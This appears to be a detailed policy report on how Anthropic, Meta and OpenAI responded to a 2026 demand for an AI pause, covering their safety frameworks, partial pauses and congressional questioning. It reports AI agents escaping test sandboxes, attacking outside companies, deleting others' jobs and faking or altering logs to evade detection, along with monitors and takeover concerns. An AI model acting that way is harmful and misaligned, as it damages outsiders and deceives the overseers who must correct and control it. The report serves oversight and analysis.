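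Another disclosure weakens the argument about concealment. During reinforcement learning, Anthropic accidentally let models' written reasoning influence their rewards, in an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. Developers try to avoid this because it can teach a model to write harmless-looking reasoning. Anthropic believed the error had made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring.

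#### Automated research and weapons

Anthropic also rated the risk from automated AI research as low. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, and this had made its research significantly faster, though Anthropic did not believe the speed had doubled. In one test, models had to find the causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. An unreleased model, Model 2, succeeded on 62.8% of them, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thought a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

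This rating also explains why the 2026 policy's two promises to delay did not apply. Both concern highly capable models, and Anthropic had concluded that it did not have one, though it was less sure than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as admitting that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities."

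Anthropic judged the weapons risk to be low but not negligible. It estimated the risk from new kinds of biological weapons by multiplying the chances of several events. It put the chance that a given hostile group would try to develop one at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone would then use the weapon or release it by accident at 5% to 20% per decade. Its high estimate for a catastrophe was about 1 in 50 per decade. Mowshowitz thought several of these figures were too low, and pointed out that even a 2% risk per decade of something far worse than Covid-19 would be extremely serious.

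#### Why Anthropic kept going

Finally, Anthropic compared these dangers with the benefits of being a leading AI company. It admitted that it speeds up the whole field, because rivals copy its models' outputs, learn from its research and invest more when it succeeds. It weighed this against its safety research, its support for some AI legislation, its openness about risks and its decision to restrict access to Mythos Preview, and concluded that continuing was worth the risk. Mowshowitz saw some merit in this but said that Anthropic could not be objective about it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review but had not done so.

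The case for continuing depends on Anthropic following its own safeguards, and the report contains several examples where it didn't. In the largest, Anthropic had marked traffic from contractors who gave feedback on its models as internal. As a result, it ran 133 million exchanges, involving roughly 50,000 people, without its bioweapon filters over about eleven months. Anthropic considered the actual danger low, and Mowshowitz agreed that the main concern was that similar mistakes might exist elsewhere. In another case, an employee whose AI use nobody was monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents without the usual permission checks, and Anthropic noticed only when the first agent deleted other people's computing jobs.

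Anthropic deserves credit for revealing these failures, most of which outsiders would never have discovered. But the failures show that the condition "if the safeguards are followed" is harder to meet than it sounds.

Anthropic also announced that it had no plans to release Model 2, but this was not a pause. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to sell, and its staff were already using Model 2 heavily for coding and for generating data. Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly. An analyst who goes by ChrisGPT told the outlet that Anthropic would most likely be first to build artificial general intelligence if its rivals slowed down and it did not. By that account, the worry about falling behind that led Anthropic to drop its pledge might have applied to its rivals in August.

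### What Anthropic paused

Two and a half weeks later, in its post of 31 August, Anthropic disclosed three pauses, all affecting models it had not yet released.

| Work | Length of the pause | Position on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests by outside organizations | Not given | Resumed under new rules |
| Anthropic's own hacking tests | "Briefly" | Resumed with new safeguards |
| RL in higher-risk environments | "Several weeks" | Mostly resumed; some environments still on hold |

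An RL environment is a set of practice tasks, with the tools a model may use and the rules for scoring it. Anthropic stopped using the riskier environments while it built a monitor to detect attempts to escape or misuse them. Some remained on hold until staff could check them by hand, and others until Anthropic had finished an improved monitor. In its post, Anthropic does not say how much of its training was affected, and it mentions no halt to pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Fortune's description of a pause in the "training of unreleased models" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*) is therefore too broad.

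Anthropic built a similar monitor for its hacking tests. The monitor blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest tests to more secure environments and searched the records of recent tests. In its own sandboxes, it found no models that had broken out to reach outside systems, but it found some that had exploited setup errors.

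Outside testers now have to check that the sandbox is sealed before each test. They also have to make sure the task can be solved, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around the rules. Finally, they have to give instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model that it has no access. The models in the July incidents were wrongly told they had no access, which may have encouraged them to treat real systems as simulated.

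Anthropic had a further reason to examine its RL environments. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating, all taken from its real training or quality checks. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organizations' systems and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. None of the publicly available Claude models that Anthropic tested in the same hacking simulations behaved as badly. The experiment shows that flawed training tasks can produce dangerous behavior, but not that they caused the July break-ins. Anthropic suggested only that they may have contributed.

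Some of the measures in the post began well before the pauses and cannot have been a response to Sanders' August letter. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its RL environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those it was using. That spring it also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work and stopped developing most new product features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer, although Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* describes the transfer as ongoing.

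### When the pauses began

Anthropic gave no start dates. It wrote only that it had stopped the hacking tests "after the incidents" and had made the changes described in the post "over the past month." It began searching its records on 23 July, according to Rep. Casar's office, and published its findings a week later.

Most of the RL training had resumed by 31 August, so if Anthropic's "several weeks" means at least three, the pause began on or before 10 August, the day of the letter. This evidence on timing is weaker than the evidence for OpenAI. But Anthropic had an obvious reason to act by 30 July, and another on 4 August, when the UK AI Security Institute reported on Mythos 5. Anthropic told Axios that it had paused the training environments to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. Its post does not mention Sanders.

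The July statement on pacing by AI company employees may have had more influence than Sanders' letter. Nolan reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic as a direct result of the statement, which Amodei and two of his cofounders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, had signed. The evidence for this link is also thin, because Nolan's example is a post by Roon, a pseudonymous commentator, who posed it as a question.

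When Anthropic argued on 14 August that it did not need to pause, it was probably already holding back some of its training. A pause that lasted more than 17 days and ended by 31 August must have been in force on 14 August. On 18 August, Axios contrasted Anthropic with OpenAI and reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might call for a pause like OpenAI's.

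Strictly speaking, the two positions are compatible. The report covered the period up to 15 July and concerned whether the dangers of Anthropic's most capable models justified stopping work on them. The partial pause gave engineers time to repair particular tests and training environments, which a company can do while believing that its models are safe enough to keep developing. But OpenAI had presented very similar repairs as a pause, and Anthropic left this contrast uncorrected for almost two weeks. Anyone comparing the companies in the meantime, including Sanders, would have concluded that only OpenAI had slowed down.

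Anthropic's later assessment of the incidents also undercut its confidence in its models' behavior in one respect. The company altered the record of one test to make it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and attacked anyway. Anthropic stressed that its models had only ever tried to solve the exercise.

### Pausing at the company's discretion

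Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the companies' temporary changes of pace were "a good first step." But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions." He also thought companies needed to use the extra time to introduce serious preventive controls, which still seemed to him missing.

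Anthropic's new monitors address part of that last complaint, since they stop an action instead of reporting it afterward. But when Anthropic wrote the post, it was still building controls to keep its employees from accidentally running models with weaker protections.

His description of the pauses as ad hoc is accurate. The 2023 policy specified in advance what would make Anthropic stop and what it had to do before continuing. In August 2026, Anthropic used the freedom to pause that it had spelled out in April. It chose which environments to stop using, decided when they were safe again and told the public afterward. It has asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review the incidents independently, which could make its account of them easier to check. In the same post, Anthropic called for a verifiable arrangement "as soon as possible" that would bind the whole industry on the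 pace of development.

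## Meta: no comment and continued development

A Meta spokesperson declined to comment to the New York Times on 10 August, and no later reply to Sanders appears to be public. Meta has not announced a pause or delay. On the day of the letter, it published a long essay in which Zuckerberg argued against slowing American AI companies down, and in October it released more capable models.

### The promise to stop development

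The promise that Sanders quoted comes from Meta's (2025) Frontier AI Framework. Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development and implement the measures outlined in Table 1." Sanders ended his quotation after "stop development."

In the table, Meta explains what it meant by stopping. The company would limit access to the model to a few experts, try to reduce the risk to a moderate level, and investigate whether anything else would still prevent a catastrophe. If it found such barriers, it would add new scenarios to the framework and rate the model again. If it found none, it would not develop that model further until it had adequate mitigations. Meta could therefore end a stop by changing the model's rating, without adding any new safeguard. The table also covers only the model in question, whereas Sanders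 asked for a pause in AI development generally.

To set the threshold, Meta listed the catastrophes it wanted to prevent and wrote "threat scenarios," descriptions of how someone could use a model to cause one. A model was critical if it would "uniquely enable" at least one scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk under its release plan. One hacking scenario was a fully automated attack on a large company's network with state-of-the-art defenses. Another was the automated discovery and use of software flaws that would take human experts at least a month to find. Other scenarios involved large-scale fraud and scams, or chemical and biological weapons, and no scenario involved a model acting against its developer's wishes.

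Under Meta's framework, unnamed senior decision-makers at the company had the final say on how dangerous a model was. They could consult outside experts but did not need anyone else's approval. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that the threshold for hacking seemed very high and that the mitigations Meta described were unpromising.

### The April 2026 replacement

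Meta replaced the framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 7 April 2026, four months before the letter. The table compares the two.

| | Frontier AI Framework, 2025 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model critical | It would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or releasing it would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
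| What Meta does | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| Who decides | Unnamed senior decision-makers | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Dangers covered | Hacking and large-scale fraud; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |

Meta kept most of the sentence Sanders quoted but deleted the words "stop development and." In the new version, Meta promises only to implement the measures in the table. It recorded the change from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" in a log at the end of the document. Meta called the new policy "more rigorous" in its announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

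That description is partly fair. "Substantially contribute" is a lower threshold than "uniquely enable," so more models could count as critical, and the policy now covers dangers that arise while Meta is still developing a model. The policy also still includes a conditional stop. Meta says it will continue developing a critical model only if it has completed its risk assessments and shown that its safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower." It acknowledges that the security such a model requires is "functionally incompatible with continued active development."

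But Meta no longer says outright that it will stop. The condition in the table is also vaguer than the one in the text. It allows development if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels," and Meta's executives decide what is acceptable.

The new policy is more specific about mitigation. Meta can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its answers, monitor users, check their identities or limit who has access. For example, Meta would consider it acceptable if a model refused or safely answered at least 80% of the questions in a test on biological weapons, and at least 40% when testers used typical tricks to get around its refusals. These measures mainly limit what people can do with a finished model. They would do little to contain a model in a hacking test, where developers often switch refusals off.

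Meta was already applying the new policy when Sanders wrote. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, uses the policy to rate the model later involved in the security incident. The old framework may still have been easy to find, though. ConductAtlas, a service that automatically tracks companies' policies, lists in its *Change record* (2026) a 7 August change to the Frontier AI Framework's web page that affected only a news headline. Sanders gave the correct year for Meta's promise but, as with Anthropic's pledge, did not mention that the company had since rewritten it.

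### Whether the break-in would have triggered the clause

Before the incident became public, Meta had rated Muse Spark 1.1 below the critical threshold. In the July report, it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, posed a high risk of helping people carry out catastrophic cyberattacks. It rated the loss-of-control risk "moderate or lower." With safeguards, Meta gave every risk that rating and released the model.

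The break-in arguably should have led to at least a temporary stop under the 2025 framework. The old framework said Meta would pause development to investigate if a model merely appeared to enable one of its scenarios. Muse Spark 1.1 attacked a real company without anyone directing it to that target, which resembles the automated attack in Meta's first hacking scenario. Meta had named solving complex, professional-level hacking challenges as an example of the ability such an attack would require. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level tasks, with one attempt at each.

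The case against is stronger because Meta's scenario involved a fully patched corporate network and a serious goal, such as holding the company to ransom or stealing its most important intellectual property. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann reported changes to the hacked company's internal systems, but these do not show that the company was well defended or that the damage was close to catastrophic.

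Muse Spark 1.1 also did poorly on longer attacks. On CyScenarioBench, a test of multistep hacking, it scored 0.5%, compared with 26% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 16.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Irregular, the firm whose misconfigured test led to the break-in, had found a similar weakness in an earlier version. Its *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model sometimes broke into a target but could not reliably combine the steps of a full attack. It is hard to argue that Muse Spark 1.1 "uniquely" enabled anything when its rivals were better at hacking. Meta could also argue that it mitigated the immediate danger by closing the internet connection.

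The case for a stop is somewhat easier to make under the 2026 policy. In its equivalent hacking scenario, the target needs only the defenses typical of its kind of organization, and the model needs only to be a material factor. But the attack must still cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, and no public account of the incident describes either.

More surprisingly, the new section on loss of control sets thresholds for only two problems: Meta losing the ability to judge a model's safety before release, and losing the ability to monitor a model in operation. It lists losing the ability to contain a model only as a subject for further research. A model could therefore get out of a test and attack an outsider without reaching any of these thresholds, although Sanders emphasized this danger most.

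On the public evidence, the break-in probably did not trigger either version of the promise. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Meta has published so little about what happened. Blunt Rochester asked for much of the missing evidence, including complete transcripts, which other systems the model could have reached, and how likely similar behavior would be with the usual safeguards on. She also asked whether any Meta model had previously gained unauthorized access to outside systems. Meta's policy calls for promptly updating a model's published risk assessment if a major incident materially changes it.

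### Zuckerberg's essay

Zuckerberg's essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, is dated 10 August, the same day as the letter, but it was not a reply to Sanders. It does not mention him or his letter, and it runs to about 6,500 words. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), it came out on Monday morning, and Zuckerberg had given an interview about it beforehand. Some news outlets covered the essay and the letter together, including the UAE newspaper The National in *Bernie Sanders warns tech entrepreneurs over dangers of unregulated AI* (Combs, 2026).

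Zuckerberg had also been making the same case for weeks. Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) reported on 23 July that he was promoting the message that "the future is for everyone." Five days later, Zuckerberg (2026) repeated the message in a Wall Street Journal opinion piece, *The AI Future Is for Everyone*.

#### Risk

In the essay, Zuckerberg accepts that AI could cause job losses, help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and escape human control. But he told Axios that he worried more about centralization than about any of the specific risks others were discussing. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent hacking tool, they could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, people would use the tools to find and repair weaknesses, and systems would become more secure than they are today.

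He applies the same reasoning to AI that might turn against people. He wants many AI agents, each serving a different person or business, to keep one another in check. In his view, the most dangerous course would be for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

This leads him to reject one of the main reasons for a pause. He calls it "fundamentally flawed" to think that developers could perfect a single benevolent superintelligence given enough time, because people have conflicting values and no single system could serve all of them. This is a reasonable objection to putting one system in charge of everything, but it does not address Sanders' narrower complaint that companies cannot reliably control the models they are building now. Extra time could help with that even though people's values conflict.

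Zuckerberg also does not explain how wider access would have prevented a break-in that began inside a test. He cites the Hugging Face incident as an example of a company using widely available models to repair its systems, but leaves out the attack by Meta's own model, which Meta had disclosed five days earlier. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, pointed to the recent hacks and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. Aguirre wanted governments to arrange a pause.

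#### Speed

Zuckerberg opposes policies that slow the release of American models "even by a month," because he thinks they could let foreign competitors take the lead. He describes AI as probably the most competitive industry in history and says a two-month lead is extremely valuable. As an alternative, he wants companies to give the government partly trained versions of new models, so it can use them to find and fix flaws in critical systems before the finished models come out.

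Zuckerberg does allow that taking more time to deal with new risks might be safer if American companies were more than a few months ahead, but he doesn't commit to doing so. Similarly, one of the promises to delay in Anthropic's 2026 policy applies only while the company has a significant lead.

He is more permissive about AI that improves itself. He argues that a company will fall behind if it does not devote substantial computing power to such a system, so Meta and others must build enough capacity to do this while reserving most of it for people's own goals. If a self-improving system showed signs of harmful behavior, he says, companies should "coordinate and adjust appropriately." He does not say which signs would be serious enough or whether adjusting could mean stopping.

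Zuckerberg does announce one new check on Meta in the essay. The company's independent board of directors will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. He writes that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. The board's new power could make it harder for him to push through an unsafe release, but he does not extend it to training or testing, the stages at which Sanders wanted the companies to stop.

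### Releases after the letter

Meta released another model, Muse Glimmer, on the day of the letter. It is small enough to run on a personal computer, and Meta let anyone download its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The company also planned to release the weights of a version of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 in the following weeks. A developer cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded, so a later pause at Meta would not remove Muse Glimmer from use.

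On 12 October, nine weeks after the letter, Meta introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Its announcement, *Muse Wonder* (2026), described them as its most capable models and claimed state-of-the-art results on AI agent tasks. By 9 November it had added Muse Ember, a low-cost model.

These releases do not rule out that Meta interrupted some work, since OpenAI and Anthropic also released new models after their partial pauses. Outsiders know the extent of those pauses mainly because the companies described them, and Meta has disclosed nothing comparable.

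## House Democrats' letters and Anthropic's written reply

On the day Sanders sent his letter, a group of House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent three letters about the same security incidents. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus and later joined Sanders on his bill to ban superintelligence. The group asked Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, to schedule hearings, and sent detailed questions to Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies answered in writing, and Casar called both answers insufficient.

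| Recipient | Signatories | Request | Deadline | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson | 19 | Open hearings with AI chief executives | None | No known reply |
| Anthropic | 22 | Logs of the incidents and answers to 17 questions | 24 August | Reply on 24 August |
| OpenAI | 29 | Logs of the incident and answers to 23 questions | 24 August | Reply on 31 August |

Thirty-one members signed at least one letter, and 17 signed all three. Casar and Doris Matsui of California led the letters to the companies, and the other signatories included Ro Khanna and Pramila Jayapal. Casar did not write to Meta, although it had disclosed its own break-in five days earlier. Senator Blunt Rochester had already sent Meta her questions, and it is unclear whether the company answered her.

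### The questions to Anthropic

In their letter to Amodei (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), the members asked Anthropic to release the logs of what its models had done. Many of their questions concerned how the break-ins had gone unnoticed, including when each test began, whether Anthropic had checked the environment that Irregular ran for it, and why Irregular had not detected anything. They also asked how Claude had "tried and failed" to get real money during one of the incidents.

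Beyond the three known cases, the members asked how often in the past year a model in use inside Anthropic had acted outside its limits, for example by evading monitoring or changing its own permissions. They also asked which company systems would let such a model influence the training or safety testing of a future one. A model with that access could, in principle, make a dangerous successor look safe.

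Anthropic had blamed the incidents on operational failures more than alignment, because the models seemed to believe that their internet access was simulated. The published evidence for that belief was the models' written reasoning. The members pointed out that Anthropic's research had found such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behavior. They asked whether the company had tested the explanation in another way, such as by examining the models' internal activity or rerunning the tests under different conditions.

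The members came close to Sanders' demand in only one question, when they asked whether Anthropic would commit to guardrails that guaranteed no repeat, and whether it would keep pursuing self-improving AI before those guardrails existed.

### Anthropic's reply and Casar's follow-up

Anthropic replied by the deadline, and Casar (2026) described and quoted the reply in a follow-up letter to Amodei on 2 September. Much of the reply repeated what the company had published on 30 July, including its assurance that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the break-ins. Anthropic also mentioned follow-up experiments on what the models had believed.

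Casar complained that Anthropic had withheld the logs and had not fully answered most of the questions. He considered the most notable gap to be the one about models in use inside the company: how often they had acted outside their limits, whom Anthropic had told, and which systems they could reach. According to Casar, Anthropic also did not fully explain:

- whether anyone had warned it of the risk;
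- what instructions it had given the models;
- how a model had tried to get money, and how close it came;
- when staff must report an incident to the company's leadership, the affected organizations and the government.

On guardrails and self-improving AI, he wrote, "Your response is silent on both."

Casar's list was not entirely fair, because some of it was not in the first letter. He faulted Anthropic for not saying which models and types of test its search of 141,006 runs had covered, but in the first letter the members had asked only whether the company had found every unauthorized action and how it could be sure. He also asked whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July and presented this as question 4 of the first letter, which was actually whether anyone had warned Anthropic that it was at risk of such an incident. But his main complaint holds, because the members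 had asked plainly on 10 August about models in use inside the company.

Casar also asked a new question about putting training runs on hold. He wrote that OpenAI had put its largest planned run on hold while it checked its safeguards, and asked whether Anthropic would do the same with comparable training or releases until METR, the nonprofit evaluator, finished reviewing the incidents. Anthropic could not have answered this on 24 August, and Casar's example was out of date because OpenAI had restarted its run on 28 August. This was still the closest Casar came to asking for a pause, and he was more precise than Sanders because he specified what would end it.

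Casar argued that without the logs, nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate its claim about the safeguards. The objection is reasonable, but publishing raw logs of an attack could expose the victims' data or teach others the method. Casar had asked for the logs to be made public and did not propose confidential access for lawmakers, which Anthropic would have found harder to refuse. He also asked the company to publish METR's findings in full and a technical report as detailed as OpenAI's.

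Anthropic's 31 August post partly answered the question about what the models had believed. Its findings about convenient reasoning and the altered test of Mythos 5 support the members' suspicion that the models' mistaken belief that they were in a simulation did not fully explain their behavior.

Casar asked for full answers by 15 September. If Anthropic sent any, neither side appears to have published them. In October the company disclosed further incidents, many involving federal and local government websites. According to Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops*, Claude had submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police. There is no sign that Casar prompted the disclosure, but it shows he had good reason to ask about other incidents.

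### OpenAI's reply

In a podcast published on 28 July, Altman said that OpenAI "paused training" after detecting the Hugging Face incident. In their letter to him (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), the House Democrats asked whether he meant all of OpenAI's models or only the prototype involved, and on what basis the company had decided that any resumed training was safe. Altman's remark is further evidence that OpenAI began stopping work before Sanders wrote his letter, although he may have meant only the prototype, which the company had stopped training by 25 July.

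The members also examined OpenAI's safety policy more closely than Sanders, who had not cited the company's risk ratings. They asked how OpenAI had rated the models in the attack under its Preparedness Framework, who had made the decision, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test. They also raised a model that OpenAI had released in February and rated as high risk for hacking. According to the members, OpenAI had omitted the framework's prescribed safeguards against misalignment on the grounds that the model could not act on its own for long periods. They argued that OpenAI's models had now clearly shown they could, and asked what the company was doing to comply.

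OpenAI's reply was a week late. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reports that the company was developing ways to shut down AI systems automatically. OpenAI also promised closer monitoring and said it had made the internet harder for models to reach during safety tests. It had described similar work in its technical report five days earlier, so the reply is not evidence that lawmakers caused these changes.

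In his follow-up to Altman, Casar (2026) objected that OpenAI had mostly referred him to material that was already public, including a conference talk, its own post and an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. He considered the investigation too narrow. The investigators had six days of supervised access and could examine only events from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI's agents had first broken through its internet restrictions on 26 May.

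The published reports showed that the attack was much larger than OpenAI first described. Casar cited their findings that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated through an improvised message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents had faked records of their actions or tried to alter logs to avoid detection, and none had alerted a human.

Casar still wanted to know how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, how the company had rated them, and whether it had informed law enforcement. OpenAI, too, had not said whether it would keep pursuing self-improving AI before guardrails were in place. Casar did not list the question about paused training as unanswered, and by then OpenAI had described its pause publicly. He set the same deadline of 15 September, and no second reply from OpenAI is known.

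Other lawmakers sent OpenAI specific requests. In a letter of 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked Altman for a briefing on the attack. On 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, sent questions with a deadline of 24 September (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). He accused OpenAI of taking steps that would make similar investigations harder and called for mandatory independent audits.

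### Why Casar got written replies

Casar received written answers from both companies, while Sanders is not known to have received one from any of the three he addressed. This is only partial evidence that specific questions with a deadline work better than a general demand to stop, because the two men asked for different things. Casar mainly wanted information, much of which the companies were already collecting and publishing, so they could reply easily. Sanders wanted them to stop, and to reply in writing they would have had to either agree or openly refuse.

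According to Casar, both companies ignored his question about self-improving AI, even though it was specific and had the same deadline as the rest. They answered many of his questions about what had gone wrong, but not this one, which might have restricted what they did next. A more precise letter from Sanders might therefore have drawn a reply without bringing a pause any closer.

The number of signatories may also have helped Casar, since Sanders signed alone. The deadline had little force because, as The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* explains, members of the minority party cannot call a hearing or issue a subpoena. When OpenAI missed the first deadline, Casar could only write again.

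The replies were still useful because Casar could compare them with his questions and publish a list of what each company had left unanswered. Sanders had asked no questions, so he could not show that a company had avoided one. A company may also have answered him privately.

### The request for hearings

Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) urged Speaker Johnson to schedule open hearings immediately, where the heads of the largest AI companies would answer questions under oath and independent experts would testify about the dangers. The request depended on Johnson and the Republican committee chairs. Delia Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat who led the letter with Casar, is her party's senior member on the House cybersecurity subcommittee. The signatories cited the break-ins and the threat to millions of jobs, and wrote that Congress had "completely failed to respond" to the dangers of AI development.

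Johnson was unlikely to side with Casar. The Next Web reported that he had described a "light touch" framework for AI after meeting Altman in June. He does not appear to have answered Casar, and there is no sign that the House held the hearing.

In television interviews on 13 September, Johnson said he wanted to "resist Congress jumping in and imposing some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). He said that AI companies could halt their work at any time and should take the lead on safety. He preferred to bring their leaders together with President Trump and members of Congress.

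That meeting took place at the White House on 29 September. In his office's *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026), Johnson said he had urged it for weeks. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Amodei and Zuckerberg were among the executives at the lunch, and that Johnson did not commit to any legislation afterward. The executives signed a voluntary statement on safety, but Casar had wanted them to testify under oath in an open hearing.

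A Senate subcommittee led by Republican Josh Hawley held a hearing on AI the next day, though nothing links it to Casar's request. Witnesses included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) warned that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to automate AI research, the subject on which neither company had answered Casar. He gave them about a 50% chance of succeeding by the end of 2028.

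## Arguments for and against the pause among commentators

Few commentators argued with the letter itself. Most of the debate came after 3 September, when Sanders repeated his demand and announced legislation, and some of the best arguments on both sides concern pausing in general. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, published the fullest reply to the letter three days after Sanders sent it.

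### The Cato Institute's reply

Londoño (2026), in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, argued that Sanders' examples were "hardly a reason to pause AI development" and that some should even encourage faster growth. He accused Sanders of relying on "half-truths or complete misunderstandings." Londoño mistakenly named Google instead of Meta as a recipient of the letter, though he later discussed Meta's break-in, and the error does not affect his argument.

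Londoño began with the cases at Anthropic and Meta, in which testers had mistakenly given a model internet access. He quoted Anthropic's explanation that its model had treated real systems "as part of the exercise." He concluded that human error was the cause and that it would be unfair to hold back the models because of their testers' shortcomings.

He was right about how the incidents began but left out that one Claude model had recognized its target was real and carried on. Later in August, Anthropic acknowledged alignment problems as well as operational ones. The setup errors allowed the models to reach outsiders but don't fully explain why the models attacked them.

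Human error is also an awkward defense against a letter about companies losing control, because if testers' mistakes expose outsiders to attack, the company's control has failed whether or not the model is to blame. The sponsors of three state AI safety laws were more alarmed than Londoño. They called the recent behavior of AI agents "a warning shot to us all" in New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published on 3 September. They feared for digital infrastructure if researchers could not reliably stop models from going rogue.

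Some commentators prefer an explanation between human error and a rogue AI. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an essay about how a pause might work, reports a comparison between addiction and the models' behavior in OpenAI's Hugging Face attack and in a British test where a Mythos model used fake accounts to pressure a software project's maintainer. On this view, training has left the models fixated on success without giving them a deeper hostile goal. That fits OpenAI's finding that its training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and suggests developers could fix the problem by changing how they train models.

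Londoño accepted that OpenAI's case was a stronger example of lost control, and compared it to a story in which a monkey's paw grants wishes in ways the wisher never foresaw. But he thought the attack had taught defenders that a model could find new ways into real systems without seeing their source code. He wrote that companies should treat it as "a blueprint for improving testing environments" and keep developing.

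OpenAI learned a lot from the attack, though the attack harmed Hugging Face. Londoño presented better testing as an alternative to pausing, but OpenAI and Anthropic found they needed to do some of both. They paused only in limited ways to make particular repairs, which is closer to what Londoño wanted than to a general stop.

His most important argument was that a pause would let attackers catch up. He thought a well-staffed group could have carried out the same attack with a model somewhat behind the frontier and more human work. Defenders therefore need the best models to stay ahead. Astra later found flaws that defenders would want to repair, which supports his argument. The objection is especially hard to answer because Sanders wrote to only three companies. Google and Chinese developers could have continued, and attackers could have used their models.

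However, defenders could keep using their existing models to find and fix flaws during a pause, and how quickly attackers caught up would depend on who else paused. Londoño also counted the protection that new models offer but not the danger they pose during development, although the attacker in July was a frontier model.

Finally, Londoño pointed out that the AI-designed viruses had overcome bacteria resistant to a natural virus and might help treat infections that drugs cannot cure. He argued that a pause would stop such breakthroughs and also harm young entrepreneurs, public services and farming.

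Londoño described the viruses more accurately than Sanders did, but a pause at the three companies would not have stopped this research, and businesses and governments could have kept using existing AI. His argument applies only to a pause on all AI development, although Sanders invited that reading by setting no limits on the pause. Londoño did not address the danger that someone might use similar methods to design a virus that infects people.

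### Support for the pause

The letter attracted little public support from organizations that might have welcomed it. PauseAI, ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which all want to stop or slow the development of advanced AI, do not appear to have commented on it. Sanders quoted Yoshua Bengio, but Bengio's remark was about the security incidents, not the letter or a pause.

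Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune in July that he had talked to many of the AI company employees whose signatures Sanders cited, and that "they don't want a pause." He said the companies wanted the option of slowing down at some point, with support from a third party.

Sanders (2026) made a more detailed case in September in *Pause AI Development NOW*. He quoted messages that OpenAI's agents had sent one another around the time of the July attack, including "We should obey collective" and "Sacrifice rational." He also quoted Ajeya Cotra, one of the incident's independent investigators, who felt that the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." Cotra expected very rapid progress over the next six months and was not sure there would be another warning before it was too late.

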